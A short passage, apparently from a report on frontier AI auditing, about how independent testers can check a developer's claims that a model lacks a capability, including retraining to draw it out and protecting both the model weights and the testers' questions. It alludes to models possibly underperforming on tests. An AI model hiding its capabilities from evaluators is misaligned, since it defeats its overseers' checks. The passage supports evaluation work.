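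A regulator could prevent this by choosing the second tester itself and crediting the inability only if the developer permits retraining. The tester could work on the developer's computers so that the weights stay there, but it would also want to hide its questions from the developer. Anthropic and AISI have tried out software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in public use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Until the software works on larger systems, either the developer has to trust the tester with the weights or the tester has to trust the developer with its questions.
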